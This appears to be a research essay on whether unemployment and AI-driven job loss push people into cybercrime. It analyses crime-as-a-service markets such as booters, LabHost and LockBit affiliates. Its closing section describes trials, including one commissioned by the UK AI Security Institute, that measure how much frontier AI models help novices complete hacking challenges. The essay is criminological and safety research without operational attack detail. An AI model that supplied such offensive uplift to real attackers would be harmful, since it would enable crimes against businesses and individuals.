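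It is also unclear what the cybercrime figures measured. The researchers searched a commercial data service for counts of anything from bank fraud cases to data breaches and complaints on the FBI's internet crime website. None of these is a count of offenders. An American who complains to the FBI may have lost money to someone in Lagos or Bucharest, so a rise in complaints is a poor measure of how many Americans are committing crimes. Complaints could even rise with American unemployment because people looking for work fall for fake job adverts. In the Dutch case, Al-Suwaidi and colleagues explained the result by citing a news report that criminals like to launch attacks from the Netherlands because its internet connections are fast and reliable. That may well be true, but it doesn't link the attacks to unemployment among Dutch people.

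Attack traffic has the same defect. Al-Suwaidi and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by the criminologist Alex Kigerl, who examined spam from 132 countries. After he allowed for other factors, unemployment alone was unrelated to how much spam a country sent, and richer countries sent more, even with the same number of internet users per person. Spammers commonly send messages through hijacked computers, so a country can be a large source of spam because it has many computers worth hijacking. However, Kigerl found that the relationship between internet use and spam was strongest where unemployment was high. He pointed out that unemployment might give people a motive, but that unemployed people might also spend more time online.

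Differences in internet access can hide a real effect of hardship as well as create a false one. In a hypothetical rich country of 10 million people, 90% are online and one internet user in 10,000 commits fraud, which makes 900 fraudsters. In a poor country of the same size, 30% are online and hardship doubles the rate to two in 10,000, which makes 600. The rich country has more fraudsters even though hardship doubles the risk for each internet user. An analyst would need the number of offenders per internet user to see the effect, and nobody has that figure for many countries.

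Unemployment figures are not comparable either. Nigeria's official rate fell from 33.3% at the end of 2020 to 5.3% two years later, mainly because the country's statistics bureau changed its definition. It had counted people who worked fewer than 20 hours a week as unemployed, but now counted anyone who worked at least one hour as employed. A study that compared the two figures would wrongly show a large economic recovery.

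The weakest approach is to use web searches in place of crimes. Tiutiunyk, Pozovna and Zaskorski's *Innovative Approaches to Ensuring Cybersecurity and Public Safety* (2024) uses worldwide Google searches from 2014 to 2024 as a sign of people's willingness to commit cyberfraud. The searches included "Psychological pressure" and "How to find out the password", which people also type when they have forgotten their own. The researchers found a correlation of 0.97 between a combination of three searches and a combination of three economic indicators, including unemployment. The World Bank publishes these indicators once a year, so there were at most 11 values of each. With so few values and six variables to combine, a very high correlation is easy to obtain by chance. The data are also for the world as a whole, so they cannot show whether poorer places produce more fraudsters.

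### What happens to theft when unemployment rises

Thieves and burglars usually live in the same country as their victims, which is an advantage for research on these crimes. *Inside the 'Black Box' of the Nexus Between Economic Conditions and Crime* (Asllani, Goulas and Karidis, 2025) covers 28 European countries from 2002 to 2018. When unemployment was one percentage point further above its trend, property crime was about 1.3% higher. Most of the earlier estimates the paper reviews are between 1% and 2%, and the research it cites finds no consistent effect on violent crime. The effect on property crime is therefore real but small. A severe recession that added three percentage points to unemployment would raise property crime by about 4%.

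This average hides large differences. After the financial crisis of 2008, unemployment in Europe rose while property crime stayed level or fell. Asllani and colleagues suspected that government spending on unemployed people and the shadow economy had limited the effect of unemployment on property crime. The spending included training and subsidised jobs (active policies) and benefits (passive policies). The shadow economy is legal work that people do not declare, such as cash-in-hand building jobs. They split their data at the median of each factor and estimated how much property crime rose in each half with each extra percentage point of unemployment.

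| Spending on unemployed people | Shadow economy | Rise in property crime, by spending on training and jobs | Rise in property crime, by spending on benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Low | Large | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| High | Small | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| High | Large | −0.2% | −2.5% |

In Becker's condition, both policies raise *W*, the lawful (or at least harmless) income that a person gives up to commit a crime, and so does undeclared work. Training and jobs also take up time. That may be why training adds little where undeclared work is already common, while benefits, which leave people's days free, work well alongside it.

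Britain, the Czech Republic and Slovakia fall clearly into the worst group on the paper's country averages, with low spending and a small shadow economy. Leon therefore lives in the sort of country where job losses seem to push up theft the most. But the 6.8% is based on very few countries, which differ from the rest of Europe in many other ways. Support for unemployed people probably weakens the link, but the exact size of the reduction is less certain.

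The national effect of 1.3% is much larger than the Dutch registers would predict. In those registers, being without a job raised a person's odds of becoming a suspect for traditional crime by about 7%. If one person in every 100 lost their job and became 7% more likely to offend, total crime would rise by less than 0.1%. The studies measure different crimes, so the two figures need not match exactly. But the gap suggests that the people who lose their jobs in a recession were already offending far more than average, or that hardship also affects people who still have work but fewer hours and lower pay. Asllani and colleagues cite an American study that supports the first explanation. It found that people looking for work were no more likely to steal than anyone else, while people outside the labour force for reasons that few others would accept were more likely to.

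It is uncertain how far these findings apply to cybercrime. Asllani and colleagues counted thefts and burglaries recorded by police, but about half of all property crime happens online, according to an estimate cited by Tiutiunyk and colleagues. Some of the theft that was expected after 2008 but did not appear may have moved there. If online fraud responds to unemployment as theft does, a recession would raise it by a few per cent, which would be hard to notice because online fraud can grow far more for other reasons. Predictions that lay-offs will multiply the number of cybercriminals therefore need to rest on a different mechanism.

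### When fraud becomes a local trade

Online crime separates a thief's income from the local economy. A burglar in a poor town mostly steals from poor people, so his takings fall when local wages do, but a fraudster in Lagos can steal from people in Texas. In Becker's terms, American incomes determine *Y*, the gain from the crime, while Nigerian wages determine *W*. Al-Suwaidi and colleagues cite Nir Kshetri, who argued in 2010 that high unemployment and low wages attract people in developing countries to cybercrime.

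But dozens of poor countries have a gap between *Y* and *W*, and few of them are known for online fraud. Nigeria and Ghana became known for it partly because people there could learn it from someone nearby. Nigerians call online fraudsters "Yahoo boys", after the email service that early ones used. A newcomer may live with an experienced fraudster, who provides a laptop, an internet connection and ready-made messages in return for a share of the takings. This apprenticeship removes several barriers at once, because the newcomer gets the contact, the technique and a way of cashing out from the same person. Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission has raided houses that it describes as training academies.

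In Ghana, where people call internet fraud *sakawa*, much of the learning took place in internet cafés. Jenna Burrell's *Invisible Users* (2012), an ethnography of young people in Accra's cafés, describes how stories of successful scams circulated there, including among young men who had had little success themselves. Such stories raise the gain a beginner expects, whatever the real gain is. So whether people try fraud may depend less on how poor they are than on whether they know someone who appears to have become rich from it.

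Some fraudsters excuse what they do as taking back wealth from countries that colonised theirs. Relatives who benefit from the money have little reason to object, and police officers may accept a bribe. This tolerance keeps the fraud going by reducing both the shame and the chance of punishment. Speaking English also gives Nigerians and Ghanaians access to victims in Britain and America, while in French-speaking Côte d'Ivoire fraudsters known as *brouteurs* have concentrated on victims in France. Someone equally poor who speaks only a local language has far fewer people to defraud.

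Eastern Europe shows how scarce work affects people with more technical skill. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus interviewed police officers, security specialists and former offenders more than 200 times for *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). He argues that the region produced many people with a good technical education but too few well-paid technology jobs for them, and that corruption protected those who turned to crime. In the interview cited by Al-Suwaidi and colleagues, the journalist Misha Glenny similarly pointed to the combination of high unemployment and young people gifted with computers. Many of these people were not destitute, but their skills were worth much more in crime than in any lawful job they could get nearby. This is strain in a broad sense, but very different from Leon's.

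Local contact mattered in Eastern Europe as well. For *Offline and Local*, Lusthaus and the criminologist Federico Varese visited Râmnicu Vâlcea, a Romanian town known for online auction fraud, and found that offenders there often knew one another in person and depended on local protection. Most Romanian towns had similar wages but did not become centres of fraud. This is weaker evidence of cause than the Dutch registers, because Lusthaus and Varese chose places where cybercrime had flourished and did not compare them with similar places where it had not. But it suggests that hardship could have a larger effect where someone is already there to draw jobless people into fraud.

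If that is right, hardship affects cybercrime slowly and unevenly. Lay-offs in a town without experienced offenders may produce very little cybercrime for years. Once cybercrime is established in a town, it can continue after the economy recovers, because the teachers, excuses and protection remain. An analyst who looks only for a rise in cybercrime in the months after a recession would miss both effects.

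### Workers who did not choose to offend

Online fraud in South-East Asia needs separate treatment because many of the people who carry it out are held captive. Criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and neighbouring countries run compounds where workers pose online as lovers or investment advisers. The UN Human Rights Office estimated in *Online Scam Operations and Trafficking into Forced Criminality in Southeast Asia* (2023) that the groups may be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out scams. Many of them had answered adverts for ordinary jobs abroad. Guards confiscated their passports and beat people who refused to work or missed their targets.

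Becker's condition does not describe these workers, because they did not weigh the gain from fraud against a lawful wage. Hardship does make people more likely to accept a doubtful job offer abroad, and so to become victims of trafficking. Many of the workers were well educated and spoke several languages, which made them useful to the gangs. Counting 220,000 captive workers as people whom poverty turned into criminals would greatly exaggerate the effect of hardship on the decision to offend. The owners and managers of the compounds, who are not poor, made that decision.

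Some workers in the compounds are captives, but others go willingly for the wages. Some who were forced there later recruit more people, perhaps to earn better treatment. Police who raid a compound therefore have to find out how each person came to be there, and researchers should do the same before they treat arrests from these raids as evidence about motives.

### The pandemic as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks, but it is hard to use as a natural experiment because schools also closed and people spent far more time at home and online. The rise in black-market trade that Collier and Hutchings reported could therefore have come from boredom or from lost income.

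British crime reports suggest that time online explains cybercrime better than lost income does. *Cybercrime and shifts in opportunities during COVID-19* (Buil-Gil, Miró-Llinares and colleagues, 2021) found that reports of cybercrime rose in the UK and were especially high in the months of strictest lockdown. The government was then paying most of the wages of millions of workers who had been sent home, so many people had more free time than usual without losing all their income. However, the reports came from victims, who were also at home and shopping online more, so they may have been easier to defraud even if the number of offenders did not rise.

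Parti and Dearden ran the same survey in late November 2019 and again in mid-April 2020, before and after American businesses closed, but they merged the two surveys to get enough offenders. Comparing the surveys would show almost nothing about the effect of the shutdown anyway, because they covered offences over the previous 12 months. For people who answered in April, about 11 of those months came before the closures. A useful test would have to cover offences in recent weeks and compare people who lost their income with people who stayed at home on full pay.

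### AI, missing jobs and displaced developers

Lusthaus described people with technical training who cannot find technical work, and AI may be creating something like those conditions in places that have not had them before. According to Stanford AI Index figures quoted in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. An analysis by the AI company Anthropic, summarised in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI by early 2026. However, it found that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations was about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been.

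Anthropic's estimate covers the most exposed jobs in general, so the slowdown in hiring extends beyond software. Hiring is down but unemployment has not clearly risen, so the slowdown may so far have mainly affected people who never got a first job, rather than people who lost one.

Hardship among graduates who never get a first job is hard to study. When someone loses a job, researchers can compare the years before and after, as in the Dutch study, but these graduates have no job loss to date the change from. They may also be missing from unemployment figures because they stayed at university or took work in a café. Most are in their early twenties, while many of the hackers whom British police meet are still at school. If these graduates do turn to cybercrime, they would be a different group from the teenagers in police files, with more skill and probably more interest in money.

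Most people under strain find a lawful way to cope with it, as Agnew's theory allows. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that students worried about losing entry-level jobs to AI, and that the worry encouraged them to take more AI courses and use AI more often. People who respond this way still expect a career, but as a result more of them will know how to use the tools if they don't get one.

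Some members of criminal forums seem to share this worry. In the forum threads they sampled, Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI and employment, especially coding jobs, rose sharply from around the middle of 2025. Late that year, one member complained that freelance web development no longer paid because people using AI to write code were all advertising themselves as experienced professionals. Another replied that there was still room for good developers. The number of threads was small, with no AI topic the researchers tracked exceeding 100 threads in a month.

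More talk about lost work does not show that more people are turning to crime because of it. The complaints came from people already using the forums, and some members have lawful jobs and use the sites to discuss ordinary programming. Newcomers who joined because they had lost their jobs would be much better evidence, but the researchers did not measure how many there were. At the end of their paper, they suggest that lay-offs and a weak job market may push skilled developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this could become AI's most important effect on the underground, but they did not test this.

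The suggestion is plausible. Hughes and colleagues note that a booming technology industry has often drawn skilled people away from cybercrime, so a slower one could leave more of them there. But AI may also reduce what crime pays. Members of the same forums complained that some low-level online schemes were earning less, partly because AI had flooded their markets with competitors. A developer who compares crime with lawful work may find that *Y* has fallen along with *W*. Even an unemployed developer would need a way to cash out and some reason to think that the police will not come, both of which the local trades in Nigeria and Romania provided.

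The Dutch registers could help to settle the question, because they already link education, jobs and police suspicion. Researchers could compare people who finished the same IT course in 2021, when employers were hiring, with people who finished in 2024. Students who enrolled before late 2022 could not have known how AI would affect the job market by graduation, so the two groups should be fairly similar in other respects. Small numbers would again be a problem, since the original study had only 870 adult cybercrime suspects from the whole country. Researchers would also need to count online fraud separately, since a graduate who needs money may be more likely to sell fake tickets than to write malware.

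## Working out how much skill a bought attack still needs

Unlike a software developer who loses a job, Leon, the fictional warehouse worker, doesn't know how computers work, so the cybercrimes open to him depend on how much of the technical work he can pay someone else to do.

News reports are a poor guide to how much skill an attack needed. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that reports call almost every cybercrime sophisticated, and attribute this to incentives to misdescribe very ordinary events. For instance, a company that has lost its customers' records looks less careless if people believe a highly skilled hacker took them.

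A more reliable method is to split a crime into its parts and check whether anyone sells each part, at what price, and what the buyer still has to do. *Plug and Prey* examined eight ways of making money from cybercrime, including ransomware, card fraud and fake technical support, and found the same four stages in all of them. Offenders develop something, such as malware or a fake website, then distribute it, take over the victim's computer or account, and cash out. The paper divided these stages into 13 parts that a criminal might prefer to buy.

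### From home-made tools to rented services

In the 1980s and early 1990s, hackers mostly supplied every part of an attack themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe a tiny population of fairly skilled people who met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and broke into company and government networks surprisingly often. The web then brought in many more people, who began with tools that others had written. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, compare this stage to lockpicking, because most of the practice lay in learning to use someone else's tools. A very small core of hackers found flaws in software, a slightly larger group wrote tools to exploit them, and a large group of low-skill offenders ran those tools. The low-skill offenders still had something to learn, and they could gain status by working up to making their own tools.

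Many of the tools were awkward to use, so a second market developed to help buyers configure and run them. Once the tools had improved and become more standardised, sellers could earn more by combining the tool and the help into a service. A provider now runs a botnet, a network of infected computers, and rents out its power instead of selling the software to control it. Other providers install and maintain banking malware for customers who would struggle to set it up. Customers need no technical skill for the part of the crime that the provider handles, and Collier and colleagues argue that this allowed such crimes to reach a significant scale.

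Renting also benefits sellers because a customer can copy a program but not a service. In September 2022 someone leaked the software that LockBit, a large ransomware group, used to produce its malware. According to *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, people outside the group then used the software widely, presumably without paying LockBit.

The operators of a crime service have to advertise, maintain servers, answer complaints and launder the proceeds. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary of their study, likens much of this to a customer service or maintenance job, and reports that people leave because of burnout far more often than because of arrest. Low-skilled people do much of the tedious work, so crime-as-a-service has also created jobs for people who never attack anyone. Leon could answer a booter's customers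 from his bedroom, but he would be unlikely to solve his money problems that way, since PortSwigger's *Life on the wild side is often tedious* lists low pay among the common complaints in the study.

### What strangers could buy from one another

*Plug and Prey* checked how many of the 13 parts were for sale on eight anonymous markets, from Silk Road to AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017. On these websites strangers traded under false names, mostly in drugs. The study found offers for ten of the parts. Even with a keyword search of the listings, it found none for malicious JavaScript, web injects (code that alters what a victim sees on a bank's website) or customer service for victims.

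The table covers six of the ten parts on offer, and customer service. The sales figures are estimates calculated from the published share of the best-selling listings. They are minimums because the researchers counted each piece of buyer feedback as one sale.

| Part | Median price of a listing | Sales over six years | What the buyer still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | $5.45 | About $58,000 | Get it onto a victim's computer |
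| Exploits, which take advantage of software flaws | $5.26 | About $18,000 | Find computers that have the flaw |
| Botnets | $14.73 | About $47,000 | Often build or run the botnet, since many listings were tutorials or source code |
| Email lists and spam services | $7.34 | About $98,000 | Write a message that people believe |
| Hosting | $16.40 | About $1,200 | Find another host when one closes the site |
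| Cashing out | $14.85 | About $7.9 million | Turn the purchase into money |
| Customer service for victims | None for sale | None | All of it |

Almost anyone could afford the parts at these prices. If the parts had been enough to build a working business, many more people would have bought them. The FBI estimated ransomware revenue at more than $1 billion in 2016, yet sellers on the eight markets earned only about $58,000 from all kinds of malware in six years. The researchers concluded that beginners still faced bottlenecks that they could not buy their way past. TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf* mentions that experts had called the trade a "cybercrime IKEA", which describes some parts of it much better than others.

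Cashing out made up more than nine-tenths of the sales to other criminals, which makes it look like an exception, but the best-selling listings were stolen or computer-generated card details and guides to making money. Someone who buys a card number still has to spend it without getting caught, and the researchers point out that someone who sells a guide does not take over the work.

They explain the pattern with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something and when they make it themselves. Strangers can easily trade goods that are interchangeable and change hands once, such as a batch of card numbers. Negotiating with a ransomware victim, by contrast, takes days or weeks, depends on the particular victim, and gives each partner chances to cheat the other, so criminals tend to do it themselves or with people they trust. Buying even interchangeable goods takes some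 judgement. Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues found in *Go See a Specialist?* that one listing may sell in large numbers while an identical one fails, which suggests that buyers look closely at the seller.

The study has a serious gap because its data end in 2017 and it excludes subscription services and ransomware programmes, which sell through their own websites and forums. A beginner who could not assemble a ransomware business from parts might still have joined an existing programme. Records from these services that police seized or hackers leaked show much more about their customers.

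### Booters sell the whole attack

A booter's customer only has to pay and name a target. The operators do everything else, including running the servers and handling complaints that an attack didn't work. Booters are much alike, so customers can switch easily and operators compete on price and service.

Running a booter can still pay well. *Plug and Prey* cites a British police case in which a young man made $385,000 from his. At five dollars a month, that would be 77,000 monthly subscriptions, or fewer if many customers chose more expensive packages. His customers did not need to be rich or to make any money themselves.

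Booters have a very large number of customers. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that police in Operation PowerOFF, an international campaign against booters, seized 53 domains and exposed three million accounts. There are fewer customers than accounts, because people open accounts on several sites and many never buy anything. But even if only one account in 30 belonged to a separate paying customer, there would be 100,000 customers. Police contact few of them. After police closed Webstresser, a popular booter, in 2018, Krebs on Security reported that more than 250 of its customers would face legal action.

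Because booter customers have nothing to cash out, their experience is a poor guide to crimes that have to earn money.

### LabHost rented out fake websites

Phishing is tricking people into giving away passwords or bank details, often on a fake website. LabHost rented out these websites until London's Metropolitan Police and forces in 18 other countries shut it down in April 2024. *Law enforcement takes down fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* (Jacques, 2024) reports that users could choose ready-made imitations of banks, healthcare agencies and postal services, or order bespoke ones. *Coordinated global investigation brings down phishing service LabHost* (Digital Watch) reports that LabHost offered more than 170 fake sites and charged an average of $249 a month.

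Official counts of LabHost's users differ by a factor of five. Digital Watch gives about 10,000, while Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Police Lead Disruption of £1m Phishing-as-a-Service Site LabHost* reports a Metropolitan Police figure of 2,000 criminals who paid a subscription. The figures could both be right, because most of the 10,000 probably opened an account without subscribing. The police say that LabHost received around £1 million ($1.3 million) from subscribers, which is about 5,200 monthly payments at $249 each. That averages 2.6 months per person for 2,000 subscribers, but only about half a month for 10,000.

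LabHost ran for more than two years, but the typical customer did not stay long. Some may have moved to a competitor, and others may have found that a convincing fake bank page was not enough to make money. Users still had to bring victims to the page and turn the stolen details into money. LabHost helped with one step in between through a tool called LabRat, which let users manage an attack live and capture the codes that banks send to confirm a login. LabRat users therefore had to be ready to act when a victim typed in a code.

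The fee was also a barrier for the poorest would-be offenders. At the same exchange rate, $249 is about £190, or 17 hours of work at Leon's warehouse. Losing his shifts would make him keener to offend but less able to pay for the service. A price can therefore weaken the effect of hardship, unless the seller lets customers pay from their takings, as ransomware programmes do.

### Most LockBit affiliates earned nothing

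In a ransomware programme, affiliates carry out attacks with the operators' software and share the ransoms with them. According to Krebs on Security (2024), LockBit's operators handled the hosting, domains and malware, while affiliates had to find the victims and could keep 60% to 80% of each ransom. LockBit extorted more than $120 million between September 2019 and February 2024, when police seized many of its servers.

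The group relaunched that December as LockBit 4.0. Its advert promised recruits a Lamborghini and a start within five minutes, and the group replaced its vetting of affiliates with a $777 entry fee. In May 2025 someone broke into the website affiliates used to run their attacks and published its database. Gray and colleagues used the database to follow 75 affiliates over about four months.

| Stage | Affiliates who reached it | What LockBit supplied | What the affiliate had to do |
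|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an account | 75 | Access to the website | Pay the entry fee |
| Created malware | 54 | A program that generates it | Fill in details of the intended victim |
| Negotiated with a victim | 35 | A chat page and a free test decryption | Break in, run the malware and bargain |
| Received a ransom | 10 | The tool that restores the files | Persuade the victim to pay |

Creating the malware took little skill, and almost three-quarters of affiliates did it. Breaking in was much harder. Affiliates created 1,183 pieces of malware, but only 156 led to a compromised victim. This comparison understates their success, because they typically made several versions for the same target. Most compromised victims refused to pay, and Gray and colleagues consider this last stage the most critical bottleneck. The number of affiliates who failed at each stage supports that view. Of the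 54 who created malware, 19 never reached a negotiation, and 25 of the 35 who did got no money, though some may have received a ransom after the period the database covers.

Victims were often unwilling to pay. Of the 81 who discussed a ransom, 18 paid. Compass Security (2025), a security company that analysed the same leak, counted 16 payments among the 97 victims who replied to the attackers, or about 17%. The company suggests that LockBit may have deleted some of the successful cases.

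The 18 ransoms totaled $2.46 million, of which one victim paid about $2.1 million. The other 17 victims paid about $21,000 each on average, which left about $284,000 for the affiliates who collected those ransoms, after LockBit's 20% commission. Sixty-five of the 75 affiliates received nothing for their fee.

Some LockBit affiliates may not have paid the entry fee. The database records 43 as having paid in Bitcoin, but the researchers found payments for only ten of them on the public ledger. They traced $9,449 in entry payments, against $466,143 in commission, so LockBit gained almost nothing from beginners who failed. LabHost, by contrast, collected $249 whether or not its customer stole anything. An operator who depends on commission has a reason to recruit skilled people, but can only do so if they apply. Gray and colleagues think skilled people stopped applying to LockBit after the police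 operation damaged its reputation.

LockBit also shows how criminals can share work that strangers can't easily trade. Victims paid the affiliate directly, which reassured affiliates that LockBit would not keep their money. But only LockBit's administrator could restore the files, and he did so after receiving his share. His control over decryption took the place of a legal contract. It also made affiliates dependent on him, and victims sometimes had to wait until the next day for a test decryption because he was offline.

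### KillSec and its 16-year-old suspect

The KillSec case, by contrast, seems to suggest that a bought attack needs little skill. On 30 September 2026 police searched eight homes in Spain, Greece, Britain and Romania and arrested three people. Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, attributes almost 1,000 attacks to the group and identifies a 16-year-old as its main operator (*Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*). Reddick (2026), in *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*, reports that at least half of the attacks succeeded and that a suspected developer turned 18 in August. Halcyon, a security company that Reddick cites, describes KillSec as one of the cheapest ransomware services and says people with limited technical skills could use it.

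The columnist Conor O'Sullivan (2026), in *Cybercrime is for everyone*, sees the case as a sign that talent is no longer a barrier to entry. He reports that KillSec's price list included an access fee, a deposit and a percentage of each ransom. Investigators also say the group used AI to build its infrastructure and choose targets, he writes. He rightly warns against calling the boy a genius, since nobody outside the investigation knows how skilled he is.

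But the boy's age is weak evidence of how much skill KillSec's customers needed, because police suspect him of running the service, not buying it. His age isn't evidence of low skill either, since a hacker who starts as a child can have years of practice by 16. He also hasn't been convicted by any court.

How the group attacked is more informative. According to Eurojust, quoted in *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested* (Markovic, 2026), KillSec exploited poorly secured access, particularly to cloud storage, then copied the data and threatened to publish it. An attacker who only copies files does not need malware that works on the victim's machines or a tool to restore the files afterwards. Poor security also spares the attacker much of the work of breaking in. This kind of extortion probably takes less skill than LockBit's.

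It isn't clear who carried out the attacks. Police in Hamburg, where the operation was based, have identified at least four suspected members and are investigating others. If four people carried out nearly all of the 1,000 attacks in two years, each averaged about one every three days, and KillSec was a case of a few people committing a great deal of crime. If investigators instead find dozens of paying affiliates with no earlier record, that would be strong evidence that a cheap service brought in new offenders. Police may be able to tell from the seized servers who was responsible.

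### The parts that money does not easily replace

People in both ransomware groups had to make decisions that no tool automated. The choice of victim is probably the hardest to hand over. An affiliate can buy access to a network from criminals who specialise in breaking in, but someone still has to judge whether the company can afford a ransom, and a poor choice may waste weeks of work. LockBit's affiliates had to enter an estimate of each victim's revenue themselves.

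Ransomware groups also did their own negotiating. Investigators identified a suspected negotiator among KillSec's members, and LockBit left the bargaining to its affiliates, supplying only the chat page and an opening message. *Plug and Prey* found almost nobody selling help with guiding an inexperienced victim through a payment, and so suggests that this step may be the most vulnerable part of a ransomware scheme.

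Cashing out is easier to buy than it was when their data ended, at least for established criminals. FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*, a notice from the inspector general of America's bank deposit insurer, describes a service that police suspect of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. Europol linked it to over 15 international investigations. The notice calls AudiA6 one of the services that ransomware gangs trusted most, but it may not have accepted a beginner with £500 from fake tickets. Leon would be more likely to need a friend's bank account, as he would have before such services existed.

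Keeping the infrastructure running takes constant work. KillSec needed at least five servers, and investigators secured 110 terabytes of stolen data. An offender can rent servers and anonymity, but then has to trust the people who provide them. First VPN, a service that hid its customers' identities and advertised on Russian-speaking crime forums, was under investigation from December 2021 until police shut it down, and its customers had no way of knowing. Every rented service creates a record of the buyer in someone else's database, which raises the chance of punishment in Becker's condition even as the tool lowers the effort.

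For someone who buys an attack, skill in choosing and supervising suppliers replaces some of the technical skill. This is closer to a small business owner's skill than a programmer's. An organised person with criminal contacts could do well without writing any code, while a talented young programmer without contacts might not.

### Did cheaper tools bring in new people?

If attacks cost less and take less skill, cybercrime could rise because people who would not otherwise have offended start to, or because existing offenders commit more crimes. To tell which happened, an analyst would look at the number of separate offenders, how many crimes each committed and whether they had offended before. No study has counted all three before and after a tool became cheap, but the services above provide partial evidence.

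New people are the best explanation for the growth of booters. The few skilled hackers of the 1980s could not have become a market with three million accounts by working harder. Some beginners were already launching attacks with ready-made scripts before booters spread, so not every customer was new. But lower prices and skill requirements brought in a great many people, and the British police cases suggest that most of them did something petty and then stopped.

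People who rent phishing pages may be new to cybercrime but not to crime. LabHost's 2,000 subscribers may have been new to making fake websites, but if Bekkers is right about online fraudsters, many of them had already committed crimes offline. A bank has to defend itself against a phisher whether or not he used to be a robber, but a police force that counts only cybercrime will see growth that is partly existing offenders changing their methods.

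LockBit is close to an experiment, because it made joining much easier. Gray and colleagues compare LockBit 4.0 with figures that the National Crime Agency published for 2022 to 2024, and report that the share of compromised victims who paid fell from 54% to 11.5%. The 54% is doubtful. It comes from dividing 80 by 148, and they use 80 both as the number of paying victims and as the number of affiliates who received money. LockBit listed 1,876 victims on its website in that period, so 148 cannot be the total number of attacks. It is probably the number of affiliates who prepared at least one attack.

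Comparing affiliates is safer. In the earlier period, 80 of 194 affiliates (41%) received money, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) after the relaunch. If the 194 joined over roughly 23 months, LockBit gained about eight affiliates a month while it vetted them and about 17 a month when it did not. Yet the number who received a ransom fell from about 3.5 to 2.3 a month. Easier entry seems to have brought in more people without increasing the number who got paid. The comparison is rough, because the police operation had driven away experienced affiliates and the newest recruits had had little time to get paid.

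Some of the 75 were not new. In April 2025 one affiliate, who used the name Christopher, moved about $265,000 to four cryptocurrency exchanges, apparently from ransoms he had collected before the relaunch. Check Point Research found signs of similar concentration in The Gentlemen, a ransomware programme that had listed 412 victims. It traced 29 attacks to only eight affiliate contact codes. If hundreds of affiliates had shared the work evenly, there would have been almost 29 codes. The sample is small, and a team may share one code, but cheap access to ransomware does not seem to have spread successful attacks evenly among the people who have it.

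Customer lists from seized services could give a much better answer. Police could check LabHost's 2,000 subscribers for earlier convictions of any kind, then compare the share who had none with the share among people they arrest for ordinary fraud. They would have to include subscribers they never charged, since investigators are likely to pursue the heaviest users first, and those users are the most likely to have offended before.

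## Measuring what AI adds to a beginner

A booter or a fake bank page does one job for its customer. An AI model can advise on almost every part of an attack, so it might help Leon with parts that nobody sells. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than similar people do without it.

AI can add to a beginner's ability as a helper or as an operator. A helper explains what to do and writes code, and the person carries out the attack. An operator is an AI agent, a model that runs tools and takes many steps by itself towards a goal the person set in plain language. Studies of helpers have reached very different conclusions about beginners than studies of operators.

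### How an uplift trial works

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, as in medicine. Suppose 80 people who have never hacked anything volunteer, and researchers draw lots to decide which 40 get an AI model. If the volunteers could choose, those who already liked computers would probably choose AI more often, and their talent would be mistaken for uplift. In trials that include experienced people, researchers may also sort volunteers into skill tiers and draw lots within each tier, to see whether beginners gain more.

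Everyone then attempts the same tasks on practice systems. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove they got in. If 20 of the 40 people with AI succeed and 12 of the 40 without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points (50% minus 30%).

The result depends heavily on what researchers count as success. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a beginner has a 50% chance of getting through the first and a 40% chance at each of the others. The chance of completing the attack is 1.3%. If AI raises the chance at the first stage to 80%, many more beginners pass that stage, but only 2% complete the attack. Researchers who count stages would report a clear uplift, while those who count completed attacks would find an increase of less than one percentage point.

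A trial measures only ability, and under unusual conditions. Volunteers take part because researchers asked or paid them, so their effort shows little about whether Leon would bother. They have a fixed number of hours, while a determined teenager could spend months. They don't risk arrest. The practice system always contains a way in and usually has no one defending it, but the shop or player Leon wants to attack may have no weakness he can use. The time limit probably makes trials understate what beginners can do, while the other conditions mostly make them overstate it.

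Leon also has alternatives to AI, such as renting a booter. None of the experiments below compared AI with a paid service, so for crimes where such a service exists, AI may help a beginner less than the results suggest.

### The RAND trial of 157 people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the American research institute RAND to measure uplift among people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The tests covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding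 and exploiting software flaws. Three of them were end-to-end attack chains, in which a series of questions took participants through a whole attack.

| What RAND measured | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase with AI in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
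| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without improving their work at every stage. With AI, Leon might spend an evening on an attack he would otherwise have abandoned after ten minutes, but still fail to complete it.

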